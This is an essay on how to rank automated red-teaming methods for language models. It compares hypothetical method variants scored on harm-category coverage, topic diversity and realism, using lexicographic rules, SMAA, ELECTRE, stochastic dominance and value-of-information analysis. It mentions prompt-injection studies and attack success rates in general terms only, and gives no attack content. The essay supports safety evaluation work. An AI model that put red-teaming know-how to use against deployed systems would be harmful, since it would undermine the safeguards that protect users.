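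A coarse first criterion produces more ties, but a difference of one step then has a large effect. D covers 13 categories and F covers 12, so D ranks above F however large F's lead in topics. If E's success rate in one category fell from just above the 10% threshold to just below it, E would drop from first place to fourth in the ranking by coverage and then diversity. Replacing the 14 categories with a finer list would produce fewer ties, so the length of the list influences how often diversity affects the ranking.

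This rigidity is the usual objection to lexicographic rules. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) notes that a step-by-step rule is appealing when there are many criteria, but that many researchers consider it more useful as a rule of thumb than as an exact decision rule. The objection is weaker when any difference on the first criterion matters, which may be true if methods differ by a whole category of grave harm, but not if they differ by a tenth of a point in success rate.

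### Treating small differences as ties

The usual repair is a tolerance. Suppose a team puts success rate first, treats rates within three points of each other as tied, and breaks ties by realism. The rule sounds sensible, but it produces a cycle:

- H beats G. Their success rates are 50.9% and 53.5%, which count as tied, and H is more realistic.
- G beats D. Their success rates are 53.5% and 56.2%, which also count as tied, and G is more realistic.
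- D beats H, because its success rate is 5.3 points higher.

E, G and H form a second cycle, and every one of the eight methods loses to at least one other. Changing the tolerance doesn't reliably help:

| Tolerance | Result for C to H |
|---|---|
| 1 point | Same order as success rate alone, with D first |
| 2 points | D, E and G form a cycle at the top |
| 3 points | No method is unbeaten |
| 6 points | H, G and E take the top three places, and C, F and D form a cycle below them |
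| 8 points | Same order as realism alone, with H first |

The cycles disappear at the two extremes because only one criterion matters there. In between, the small gaps the rule ignores add up, as they did with dominance.

#### Tversky's experiments

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. It gives the example of an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer picks the candidate with the higher IQ if the scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. With some sets of three candidates, the employer prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

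Tversky then tested whether people would choose this way. The first experiment used five gambles, in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose by prize when two gambles were neighbours in the series and by probability when they were far apart.

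Of 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session, eight showed signs of this pattern and went on to the main experiment. Over five weeks, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight had cyclic preferences, which were statistically significant at the 5% level for five of them.

The second experiment is closer to ranking red-teaming methods because it used scores on three criteria. Tversky asked 36 undergraduates to choose between imaginary college applicants rated on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He told them that intellectual ability would naturally matter most, but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen passed a similar screening. In the main session, 30.7% of their choices among three applicants were cyclic, compared with 19.9% expected from people with consistent preferences who sometimes chose at random.

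None of the 15 had noticed the cycles. One of them, when shown them, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but found the rule reasonable when Tversky explained it. A red team could similarly adopt a tolerance in good faith and not see the problem until three methods happened to form a cycle.

These experiments don't show how common cyclic preferences are, because Tversky selected people who seemed likely to have them. Tversky's conclusion also remained controversial because his analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true order of preference, as Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered the data and argue that there is still no unambiguous evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences. Birnbaum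 (2010) tested choices between gambles and found that few people's choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder.

The dispute is about how people choose without a given rule. It doesn't affect a team that writes a tolerance into its procedure, because the cycle between H, G and D follows from the tolerance rule and the published scores.

#### Would a gentler tolerance work?

A team might try to avoid the sharp cut-off at three points by giving small differences a reduced influence instead of none. Tversky proved that this fails too. Consider any rule that compares two methods one criterion at a time, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results:

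X beats Y if Σ φᵢ(uᵢ(X) − uᵢ(Y)) > 0

Here uᵢ is the value of a method's score on criterion i, and φᵢ is a continuous, increasing function that determines how much a difference in that value counts. A lead for X must count as much as an equal lead for Y. With three or more criteria, the rule avoids cycles for every possible set of methods only if every φᵢ is a straight line, which makes the rule an ordinary weighted sum.

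The methods a team compares may never form a cycle, so a curved rule could work for years. But a team that wants a guarantee against cycles has to score each method separately instead of adjusting the differences between pairs.

Rounding success rates into fixed bands of three points prevents cycles, because every method belongs to exactly one band. However, the placement of the band edges can change which method wins. With edges at 48, 51, 54 and 57, D and E share the top band and E wins on realism. If all the edges move up by one point, D is alone in the top band and wins.

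### Pass marks

A pass mark needs only one cutoff on each criterion. Fishburn describes two rules of this kind. A conjunctive rule accepts an option only if it reaches an acceptable level on every criterion, while a disjunctive rule accepts it if it reaches that level on at least one. Neither rule can produce a cycle, because whether a method passes depends only on its own scores. But they only sort methods into acceptable and unacceptable, so the team needs another rule to rank the ones that pass.

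The dispute is then about where to set the mark. At 50% success, D, E, F, G and H pass, while C fails with 48.4%. If the team ranks the remaining methods by an equally weighted score on the scales of the full pool, F wins with 0.621, followed by H with 0.612. With the mark at 48%, C also passes and wins with 0.767. The choice between 48% and 50% therefore decides the winner, even though the team has avoided setting an exchange rate between success and the other criteria.

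A team that sets a pass mark for success rate also has to specify the budget and the judge. TAP, for example, would fail a 50% mark with ten calls to the target but pass it with thirty, according to He and colleagues' figures. A method whose true rate equals the mark will pass about half the time. A team can make fewer mistaken rejections by rejecting a method only if its whole margin of uncertainty lies below the mark, though this favours methods with little data.

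Fishburn also describes a compromise between pass marks and strict priority, in which the first criterion decides between two methods only if at least one of them is unsatisfactory on it. If both are satisfactory, the team moves on to the next criterion. This is equivalent to capping every score at the satisfactory level and then ranking lexicographically, so it gives a consistent order. With 50% as the satisfactory success rate and realism as the next criterion, the order is H, G, E, F, D, C, A, B. D gets no credit for the 6.2 points it scores above 50%, which is reasonable if the team only needs a method that works well enough.

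### Where strict priority is justified

The best-known defence of strict priority comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that equal basic liberties come before social and economic goals, so a society may not trade liberty for wealth. According to *Lexical priority* (2015), a reference entry on the idea, one of Rawls's purposes was to replace the intuitive balancing of competing values with a systematic, non-utilitarian method. Rawls explained that such an ordering "avoids, then, having to balance principles at all" (quoted in Whitfield, *The Priority of Liberty*).

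Placing one objective strictly above the others avoids having to decide how much of one to trade for another, but it is open to the same objection as before. *On the Lexical Ordering of Social States According To Rawls' Principles* (1992) points out that Rawls's second principle appears to forbid even a tiny loss to the least prosperous, however large the gain to people who are better off.

Rawls's version is less rigid than ranking methods by diversity alone, partly because a later principle comes into play once the earlier ones are "either fully met or do not apply". A team could fully meet a requirement to test 14 named harms and then turn to diversity. If the first requirement were instead to find as many topics as possible, the team could never fully meet it, so anything placed after it would almost never count.

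Rawls also allows exceptions that serve the value given priority. *The Argument for Rawls's Principles*, a set of Pomona College course notes, lists them. For example, liberty may be less extensive only if this strengthens the total system of liberty that everyone shares, and opportunity may be unequal only if this improves the opportunities of those who have less. A red team could similarly accept fewer tests of one grave harm if this let it test grave harms better overall, but not in return for covering more topics elsewhere.

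#### Gates

In red-teaming, the case for ranking one objective strictly above the others is strongest when the other scores are meaningless unless it is met. Validity is the clearest example. If a judge counts harmless answers as successes, a high diversity score shows only that the method found many ways to get harmless answers. A team doesn't need to decide how many topics to trade for validity, because the topics have no value without it. Coverage is different, since 300 topics in twelve categories are still useful if the method misses the thirteenth category.

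A requirement of this kind is a gate that a method or test must pass before anyone compares it with the others. Hu and colleagues use gates within their measurements. A test that draws four unsafe answers out of five doesn't count as a success, however natural its wording. A test also doesn't count if its wording has a similarity of one third or more to an earlier success, a limit they chose by inspecting examples.

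The validity rule for OpenAI's GPT-Red, which limits the attacker to what a real adversary could reach, is another gate. An attack that rewrites the user's own instructions would presumably succeed more often, but that success would not be evidence about prompt injection. The EU AI Act's adversarial testing requirement is also a kind of gate, because a provider must still meet it even if its model does well on ordinary benchmarks.

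A gate does the least harm when it is set low and has an independent justification. For example, any serious method can meet a requirement that people have checked the judge's error rates for that method. A gate of at least 50% success is harder to defend, because a method's other scores don't become meaningless when its success rate is 49%.

#### Severe harms and important criteria

Putting coverage first doesn't prioritize the gravest harms, because the coverage formula counts each of its 14 categories equally. Missing indiscriminate weapons lowers a method's score as much as missing defamation. Under strict priority for coverage, a method that covers everything except weapons (13 categories) ranks above one that covers weapons but misses defamation and intellectual property (12 categories). The table of A to H shows only the totals, so readers can't tell which category D and E miss.

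A team that cares most about severe harms should rank the harms before it ranks the criteria. It could require every method to test certain categories, such as weapons and child sexual exploitation, and compare coverage, diversity and realism only among the methods that do. This ensures that the chosen method tests the most severe categories, without making even a small gain in coverage outweigh any gain in diversity.

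The requirement should specify how many valid tests a method must run in each named category, and with what budget, rather than how many successes it must find. If the target model resists every request about weapons, no method will succeed in that category, and a requirement based on successes would reject them all. Counting valid tests distinguishes a method that ran 20,000 of them there and found nothing, which meets the requirement, from one that never tried.

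## What can be reported when no complete ranking is justified?

A team that cannot defend one set of weights for coverage, diversity and realism may still be able to rule some weights out. It can then rank one method above another if the method scores higher under every set of weights the team still accepts, and leave the other pairs unranked.

### Agreeing on the order of the weights

Suppose the members of a team accept only that coverage should weigh at least as much as diversity, and diversity at least as much as realism. With min-max scaling over all eight methods, infinitely many weightings fit that description, but the team has to check only three of them. Every weighting of this kind is a mixture of three corner weightings:

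(w₁, w₂, w₃) = (w₁ − w₂) · (1, 0, 0) + 2(w₂ − w₃) · (1/2, 1/2, 0) + 3w₃ · (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

The multipliers are never negative and always add up to 1. For example, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 combine 20% of the first corner, 20% of the second and 60% of the third. A method that scores at least as high as another at every corner does so under every weighting the team accepts, as is also true with upper and lower limits on the weights.

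| Method | (1, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.837 | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| F | 0.837 | 0.918 | 0.621 |
| E | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.444 |
| D | 1.000 | 0.536 | 0.357 |
| H | 0.837 | 0.418 | 0.612 |
| G | 0.837 | 0.431 | 0.529 |
| A | 0.333 | 0.243 | 0.278 |
| B | 0.000 | 0.131 | 0.218 |

C and H tie at the first corner and C is ahead at the other two, so C ranks above H. E beats C at the first corner but loses at the other two, which leaves that pair unranked. The check orders 18 of the 28 pairs, compared with three under dominance. C to H all rank above A, and A ranks above B. C and F both rank above G and H, and E ranks above D. Only C, E and F have no method ranked above them. Some of these results are narrow. For example, F ranks above H only because it scores 0.621 against 0.612 at equal weights.

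The team agreed to give coverage at least as much weight as diversity, but what this means depends on which methods are in the pool. With all eight methods, it means that one harm category is worth at least 29 topics. Without A and B, it means at least 177. The same agreement then settles the order of 11 of the 15 pairs among C to H, instead of five, and F drops off the shortlist because D and E now rank above it. The team would be safer agreeing directly on exchange rates, such as how many topics one harm category is worth.

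Another way to avoid the problem is to have the decision maker compare whole methods instead of setting weights. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) describes this indirect approach, in which the decision maker compares a few options they know well and the analyst keeps every weighting that reproduces those judgments. One option is "necessarily preferred" to another if it is at least as good under every remaining weighting, and "possibly preferred" if it is at least as good under at least one.

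Suppose a team is sure only that it prefers C to F and C to H. The weightings that fit those two judgments all give the same order for nine pairs of methods, and only C and E have no method ranked above them. Deleting A and B doesn't change any comparison between the other six methods, because the judgments directly restrict the exchange rate between topics and realism. If a team's judgments contradict each other, no weighting fits them all. The analyst can then look for the smallest sets of judgments that could be removed to make the rest consistent, and let the team drop the ones it is least sure of.

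Foster and colleagues prove that a partial ranking with four properties must come from agreement over some fixed set of weightings. The ranking must be transitive, respect dominance and make no sudden jumps, and mixing two options with a third in the same proportion must not change their order. The theorem is about rules that cover a continuous range of possible scores, so it doesn't apply to a list of eight pairwise rankings that someone believes. But a team that adopts a general rule with these properties has accepted a set of weightings, and readers are entitled to ask what those weightings are.

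A team could produce a complete ranking by ordering all the methods by their lowest scores across the same set of weightings. E would then rank above H, by 0.444 to 0.418. But E's lowest score comes from equal weights, where H scores well above it, and H's lowest score comes from the second corner. Foster and colleagues point out that a comparison of scores under two different weightings is hard to interpret.

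### Counting the weightings that favour each method

Requiring every allowed weighting to agree means that one extreme weighting can leave a pair of options unranked. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Risto Lahdelma and co-authors introduced in 1998, instead measures how many weightings favour each option. The analyst repeatedly draws a random weighting from those allowed, ranks all the options and records each option's place. The share of draws in which an option takes a given place is its rank acceptability index for that place. The average of the weightings that put an option first is its central weight vector. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) calls this an inverse perspective, because it starts from an option and finds the weights that would justify putting it first.

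With three criteria, the first-place shares are areas in the triangle of all possible weightings, so they can be calculated without random sampling. The last column gives the average weights on coverage, diversity and realism among the weightings that rank the method first in the full pool.

| Method | First place, full pool | First place without A and B | Average weights when first |
|---|---|---|---|
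| C | 46% | 29% | 0.31, 0.39, 0.31 |
| H | 30% | 21% | 0.31, 0.11, 0.58 |
| F | 19% | 13% | 0.31, 0.62, 0.07 |
| E | 4% | 37% | 0.86, 0.07, 0.07 |
| G | 0% | 0% | – |

The average weights are probably the most useful part of the table, since readers can see from them which priorities favor each method. C suits people who weight the criteria roughly equally, and E suits people who care about little besides coverage. If the team accepts the order of weights from the previous section, C comes first in 58% of the remaining weightings, F in 28% and E in 14%.

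E's share rises from 4% to 37% when A and B are removed, although no score has changed. Analysts who have no information about weights usually treat all of them as equally likely. This is not neutral, because a distribution that is even over the weights for one set of scales is uneven over the weights for another, and removing A and B changes the coverage scale. Arcidiacono and colleagues also question the usual assumption. They find a reference weighting that fits the decision maker's judgments and treat other weightings as less probable the further they are from it. This is an improvement when there are judgments to use. When there are none, the choice of distribution is as arbitrary as the choice of weights, and C's 46% share is not the probability that C is the best method.

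First-place shares can also mislead, as first-choice votes can in an election. Without A and B, E has the largest share, but C outscores E under 59% of weightings and each of the other methods under even more. E leads only because C, F and H split the remaining weightings. Bouyssou and colleagues give an example with 21 voters, where candidate *a* is the first choice of ten, *b* of six and *c* of five. Candidate *a* wins if only first choices count, although the other 11 voters all put *a* last. SMAA users can address this by publishing the share of weightings under which each method beats each other method (the pairwise winning index) next to the first-place shares.

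SMAA can draw the scores as well as the weights at random, so that the shares also reflect measurement error. For A to H, this would require error margins, which Hu and colleagues don't report. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applies SMAA to rankings of countries by AI development and gives each country a probability of holding each rank instead of a single rank.

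#### Why G never comes first

G is on the Pareto front, but no weighting puts it first. The average of C and H has the same coverage as G, but more topics (245.1 to G's 173.6) and higher realism (0.530 to G's 0.520). If topics or realism has any weight, the average of C's and H's total scores is therefore higher than G's, so at least one of the two methods scores higher than G. If all the weight is on coverage, G ties with C and H but scores below D and E.

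This result applies to weighted sums, and other rules can still choose G. For example, a team that requires at least 170 topics and then picks the most realistic remaining method would choose G, because H has 169.2. G's zero share is therefore a weaker reason to discard it than dominance would be.

### Outranking

A different family of methods does without a total score. Bernard Roy developed the first of them, ELECTRE, in France in the 1960s. For each pair of options, the analyst tests whether there is enough support for the claim that X is at least as good as Y, and no serious objection to it. If the claim passes, X outranks Y. The test has two parts:

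1. *Agreement.* Add up the weights of all the criteria on which X is at least as good as Y, ignoring differences too small to matter. The total has to reach a set bar.
2. *Veto.* The claim fails if Y is ahead of X by more than a set limit on any single criterion, however strong the agreement.

The weights work like votes here. They never multiply a score, so they don't set an exchange rate between topics and harm categories.

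One example uses the four methods that can come first under a weighted score, with weights of 0.4 for coverage and 0.3 each for diversity and realism. The threshold is 0.6. Differences of up to ten topics or 0.010 in realism don't count. A lead of two harm categories, 150 topics or 0.10 in realism triggers a veto.

| Pair | First at least as good as second | Second at least as good as first | Result |
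|---|---|---|---|
| C, E | 0.6 | 0.4 | C outranks E |
| C, F | 0.7 | 0.7 | Each outranks the other |
| C, H | 0.7 | 0.7, veto on diversity | C outranks H |
| E, F | 0.7 | 0.6 | Each outranks the other |
| E, H | 0.7, veto on realism | 0.3 | Neither outranks the other |
| F, H | 0.7, veto on realism | 0.7, veto on diversity | Neither outranks the other |

The table separates two situations that a weighted score would merge. C and F are close enough to treat as equals, while F and H are each so much better than the other on some criterion that they count as incomparable under the rule. Many people would reach the same conclusions by looking at the numbers.

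The difficulties begin when the team needs a shortlist. In ELECTRE's original version, the shortlist is a group in which no method outranks another, and every method outside the group is outranked by at least one member. Here, either C alone or F and H together qualify. If the team raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.65, only C and E together qualify, so a stricter standard of evidence adds a method that was on neither earlier shortlist. If E then leaves the pool, the two original groups qualify again, so whether F can be shortlisted depends on whether E is present. Raising the diversity veto from 150 topics to 160 would make H outrank C.

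Outranking can also be circular, since C outranks E, E outranks F and F outranks C. A team can check for circles before it publishes, as it would with majority rule, but it still has ten numbers to justify: three weights, the bar, three tolerances and three vetoes. Later versions of ELECTRE replace the sharp cut-offs with gradual ones, which makes changes in the result less abrupt but doesn't reduce the number of choices. *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) combines random sampling with PROMETHEE, another outranking family, so that an analyst can see how often a result holds when the weights change. The veto is the most useful part of outranking for red-teaming, because a team may well know how large a loss it would refuse even if it knows no exchange rate between criteria.

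### Dominance over many test problems

All these methods start from one score per criterion. A red team that tests each method against many target models has more information than that, and averaging throws some of it away. Stochastic dominance compares the whole spread of results. X ranks above Y if X's average value is at least as high as Y's under every reasonable way of turning results into value:

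E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every admissible u

Here u assigns a value to a set of scores, and E averages that value over the test problems. In the ordinary version, u is admissible if it gives a higher value to a result that is better on every criterion. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) adds a condition for criteria where the size of a difference is meaningful, such as accuracy. A larger improvement on all of these criteria must be worth more than a smaller one. Fewer functions are then admissible, so more pairs can be ordered. To check whether X dominates, a computer searches for the admissible u that is least favourable to X. X dominates if it is not behind even under that u.

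A follow-up by Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, includes a small example. Two classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) have an accuracy and a speed on each of four data sets:

| | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
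| Second classifier | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

Each classifier does better on two of the four data sets, so neither is better on all of them. But if we ignore which data set each result came from, three of the four results are the same for both. The remaining result is slow for both, but 0.96 for the first classifier and 0.99 for the second. The second therefore has the higher average value under every admissible u.

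This reasoning treats the data sets as interchangeable, which is fair if they are a random sample from a larger population. Harm categories are not a random sample, so if a red team used them as its data sets, a method's success on defamation could count the same as a rival's success on weapons. Target models, or requests drawn at random within one category, would be a better choice. The table of A to H gives only averages, so it can't show stochastic dominance.

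#### What the experiments found

In 2022, Jansen and colleagues compared eight classifiers on 16 data sets using three measures of prediction quality. With ordinary stochastic dominance, they could order only two of the 28 pairs. With the generalized version, gradient boosting was the clear winner, followed by two runners-up that they could not rank against each other.

Only one pair showed a statistically significant difference when each pair was tested separately at the 5% level. Jansen and colleagues then required every improvement to raise the value by at least 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This left the order in the sample unchanged but increased the number of significant pairs to 15, before any correction for multiple testing. They defend the adjustment with simulations in which the true order was known. The adjusted test recovered that order at least as well as the unadjusted test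 in all 12 settings. Even so, readers should be told about this minimum because it strongly affects how many pairs are significant.

The 2024 paper extends the idea to a front, which is the set of methods that no other method dominates in the generalized sense. Jansen and colleagues prove that this front is never larger than the Pareto front. On 80 data sets, with accuracy, training time and prediction time as the criteria, all seven classifiers were on the Pareto front, but only three were on the new one. They also measured how many unrepresentative data sets a conclusion could withstand. For example, their finding that four of its rivals did not outperform a support vector machine would hold even if seven of the 80 data sets had come from an arbitrary source.

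*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher et al., 2025) applies the same test to writing. It compares human continuations of 50 prompts with those of a language model under five decoding strategies, which are rules for picking the next token. Each text was rated by an automatic score and by two people who didn't know its source. The human texts had the highest average on all three measures, and the test placed them on the front, but that conclusion would no longer be supported if more than one prompt were unrepresentative. The automatic score is also a weighted combination of perplexity, coherence and diversity, so the comparison still relied on some of the arbitrary weights that the approach is meant to avoid.

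*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) relaxes dominance in another way when comparing language models on several metrics. It measures how badly the dominance condition fails and tolerates small violations. This orders more pairs but requires another threshold.

#### Describing the orders instead of combining them

A red team with results on many target models could also keep a separate partial ranking for each target and report how much those rankings differ. Rodemann and Blocher do this for optimizers, the algorithms that train neural networks or search for the best solution to a problem. They use a measure called depth to show how typical each partial ranking is. A group of observed rankings "contains" a ranking if it includes every comparison that all the rankings in the group share, and only comparisons that at least one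 of them makes. A ranking's depth is the weighted share of suitable groups that contain it, from 0 to 1.

Among Rodemann and Blocher's eight neural-network training problems, the most typical order of optimizers had a depth of 0.65, and the surprising order for *War and Peace* had the lowest, at 0.29. On a larger benchmark with 11 optimizers, 21 problems produced 20 different orders and no depth exceeded 0.21, so there was hardly a typical order to report. When they used results for problems of several sizes, the three most typical orders agreed on the weakest four optimizers but on no comparison among the other seven. An earlier analysis of the same benchmark had combined all the results into one complete ranking, and Rodemann and Blocher reasonably doubt that this ranking means much.

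Partial rankings can also expose overstated claims. The developers of one optimizer wrote that it was slightly worse than one rival on two of 13 problems and better on the other 11. Rodemann and Blocher found that even on the most typical problem, two of its six rivals beat it on at least one criterion.

### Is a partial ranking a way of avoiding the decision?

A shortlist of C, E and F leaves readers to decide how many topics a harm category is worth. In one sense this is the hard part, and someone who paid for the comparison may feel that the work is unfinished. But the people who ran the tests have no special knowledge of how to make that choice. If readers weigh topics and harm categories differently, a complete ranking will be wrong for some of them, and they won't be able to tell.

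The objection is harder to answer when the team itself has to choose. Philosophers and economists have argued that incomplete preferences leave a person open to a money pump, a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. A team that judges only by dominance may accept a trader's offers to swap E for F and then F for D. Because E dominates D, the team will then pay a small fee to get E back. It ends up with the method it started with and less money, and the trader can repeat the offers.

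One reply is that the team was free to accept the first two trades but had no reason to, whereas a person with cyclic preferences wants to make each trade. Defenders of the argument answer that rational preferences shouldn't even permit a sure loss. The dispute is then about whether preferences are defective just because they permit a foolish choice.

A second reply is to add a rule for choosing. The economist Truman Bewley, whose model of uncertainty Foster and colleagues use in their theorem, assumed that people stay with their current plan unless another is definitely better. A team that follows this rule keeps E, so the pump never starts. But the team would also turn down C, which beats E under 95% of weightings in the full pool, and a second team with the same views that happened to start with F would keep F indefinitely.

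The team can also stop the pump by comparing each new method with those it has given up, because it then refuses D. Red-teaming software doesn't disappear when a team stops using it, so E is still one of the options. Critics' objection that a rational choice should depend on the future and not on the past therefore has little force here.

A team with a complete ranking can also be exploited. Removing A and B from the pool reverses the order of C and E under the min-max score with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so a trader who controls the list of baselines could repeatedly charge the team for switching between C and E. Consistency over time protects a team. It can achieve this by fixing exchange rates between the criteria for its own decisions, but that doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept those rates.

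### What a useful report contains

Garces Arias and colleagues found that 88.0% of the 2024 papers on text generation in their survey reported several metrics, but only 7.6% analysed them together, and 28.0% used any statistical inference. A report on red-teaming methods could add a joint analysis and statistical inference to the usual table of metrics in a page or two.

A report without a complete ranking would begin with the raw scores in their natural units, along with the budgets, judge error rates, margins and success rates by category that belong on any score sheet.

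Next would come the Pareto front, with a note on any place that depends on a small gap, such as G's.

The report can list the pairs of methods that have an order and the assumptions behind each. C is better than A and B, and E is better than D, whatever the weights. Another 15 pairs have an order if one harm category is worth at least 29 topics and 0.01 of realism is worth no more than 14.8 topics. Assumptions stated in these units don't change when somebody adds or removes a baseline. If the scores have margins of error, the team can recalculate the list on resampled data and publish how often each pair keeps its order.

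Finally, readers need to know where the leader changes. For A to H, this fits into three rows:

| Value of 0.01 of realism | Leader | E leads instead if a harm category is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3.6 topics | F | About 130 topics |
| 3.6 to 32 topics | C | 105 topics, plus 6.5 times the value in the first column |
| Over 32 topics | H | 11.2 times the value in the first column, minus 47 topics |

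The table covers every weighted sum of the three raw scores, and readers can use it without agreeing on a scale or even on exact exchange rates between the scores. Someone who thinks 0.01 of realism is worth between 5 and 20 topics, and a harm category between 50 and 100 topics, can choose C without narrowing either range.

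## Can the purpose of the test settle the trade-off?

Deciding how many topics a harm category is worth is hard in the abstract, but it may be easier once a team knows what its tests are for. Hu and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose a method for discovering risks, diversity for safety training, and realism for estimating how often a live product breaks its safety policy. On their figures, this favours E for discovery, F for training and H for estimating live violation rates. C ranks first when the criteria are weighted equally, but it is not the first choice for any of these uses.

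CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a similar view after evaluating 23 red-teaming tools and related resources. It found "no universally appropriate red-teaming tool" and advises teams to start from a threat model, which describes the system, its weaknesses and the people who might trigger them. A bank's red team, for example, should get lockpicks if the bank is worried about burglars, or personnel files if it is worried about someone talking their way in.

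### Do the pairings hold?

Coverage is an imperfect measure of discovery, because one success is enough to reveal a risk, but under the 10% threshold a method gets no credit for a category in which 9% of its tests, or 1,800, succeed. A team looking for unknown failures may therefore prefer F, which has 60% more topics than E. E suits a team that needs a lot of evidence in as many categories as possible.

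Coverage is a better guide to discovery when its units are small. *AutoPI* cites a study that counted each combination of consequence, attack method and environment as a separate vulnerability. A search that only exploited known weaknesses succeeded more often than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found fewer vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

There is better evidence for using diversity to choose training data. In another study that *AutoPI* cites, adding attacks based on just two templates to a model's safety training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. But this result concerns the variety of attack techniques, while F leads in the variety of topics, and a method could cover 346 topics with a single technique.

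Hu and colleagues also trained the target model to refuse attacks their system had found, then attacked it again. After two rounds, A's success rate had fallen from 21.1% to 13.7% and C's from 48.4% to 39.4%, even though they retuned C's attacking model against the safer target each time. They did not compare training on F's output with training on D's, so the experiment doesn't show whether extra topics help. C may also be as good as F for this training. Its tests cover 7% fewer topics but read more like the requests a deployed model will have to refuse.

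The pairing of realism with live violation rates is the weakest. For one kind of harmful request, the rate is:

Violations per request = share of requests that are harmful × chance that the model complies

If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model complies with 2% of those, there are 20 violations per million requests. H's success rate of 50.9% doesn't estimate any of these rates, because H searches for requests that work rather than sampling them as often as users send them, even when they are worded naturally. *AutoPI* warns that its results do not estimate real-world risk either, since its simulated attacker knows the user's task and gets many attempts.

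A random sample of real conversations would estimate the rate better than any of the eight variants, although 100,000 requests would contain only about two violations. Realistic red-teaming can still help by showing which kinds of request to look for in the sample.

Knowing what a test will be used for therefore narrows the choice of method, but it doesn't always lead to the one that Hu and colleagues' pairing suggests. Many developers also have all three uses and one budget, so they still have to decide how much each use matters.

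### What a test is worth

Decision theory connects a test to its purpose more exactly. A test is useful if it leads to better decisions, so its value is the expected loss from the best decision without the test, minus the expected loss from the best decision with it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a flaw that would cause serious harm in use. The developer can release the model or delay it. Delaying a sound model costs $1 million, and delaying a flawed one costs nothing extra because it needs repair anyway. Two red-teaming methods are available, each of which either flags the model or clears it:

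- X uses only natural requests. It flags 60% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones.
- Y also uses strange requests. It flags 90% of flawed models, but also 40% of sound ones, because it finds failures that no real user would trigger.

If releasing a flawed model costs $3 million, releasing without a test has an expected cost of $600,000 and delaying has one of $800,000, so the developer would release. With X, the chance of releasing a flawed model is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the chance of delaying a sound one is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The expected cost is 0.08 × $3 million + 0.04 × $1 million = $280,000, so X is worth $320,000. The same calculation for other costs gives:

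| Cost of releasing a flawed model | Best choice without a test | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Release | $80,000 | $0 |
| $3 million | Release | $320,000 | $220,000 |
| $6 million | Delay | $280,000 | $360,000 |
| $10 million | Delay | $0 | $280,000 |

Y ranks above X if a missed flaw costs more than about $4.7 million, and below X if it costs less. X is worthless at a cost of $10 million, because it misses so many flaws that the developer would delay even a model X had cleared. Y is worthless at $1 million, because the developer would release even a model Y had flagged.

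The exchange rate between detection and false alarms now follows from the decision, so nobody has to judge how important detection is in general. Cutting the false alarm rate by one percentage point saves $8,000. Raising the detection rate by one point saves $6,000 if a missed flaw costs $3 million, and $12,000 if it costs $6 million.

This solves the problem of an unknown exchange rate, as long as the developer can estimate the probabilities. People may still disagree, however. If a flaw would cost the developer $3 million in lost business and the public another $3 million in harm, the developer should choose X and a regulator should choose Y. The method also doesn't help someone who cannot put serious harm and commercial delay on one scale, since the calculation needs a price for both.

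### Better for every decision

The release example fixes one decision and how bad each outcome would be. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) contrasts this approach with looking for an ordering that holds for all decisions.

 

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one test more informative than another if the first allows at least as good a result in every decision problem. For cases with two possible states, such as flawed and sound, Blackwell proved that this ordering exists exactly when someone could reproduce the second test's results by adding noise to the first's.

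Suppose an assistant reverses one in ten of X's results at random. The noisy version flags 58% of flawed models and 14% of sound ones. Any method with those rates is no more useful than X, however serious each kind of error is, because a team with X could add the same noise itself.

The converse is harder to prove. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, does it with a game that works for any finite number of states:

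1. One player chooses a decision rule based on Z's results, with a loss attached to each result in each state, and tries to make Z look better than X. The opponent chooses what noise to add to X.
2. If X is at least as good as Z for every decision, the opponent has a way of adding noise that stops the first player from gaining, whatever losses that player picks.
3. The noisy X must then match Z exactly. If some result were likelier under the noisy X in some state, the first player could attach a loss to that result in that state alone, and Z would come out ahead.

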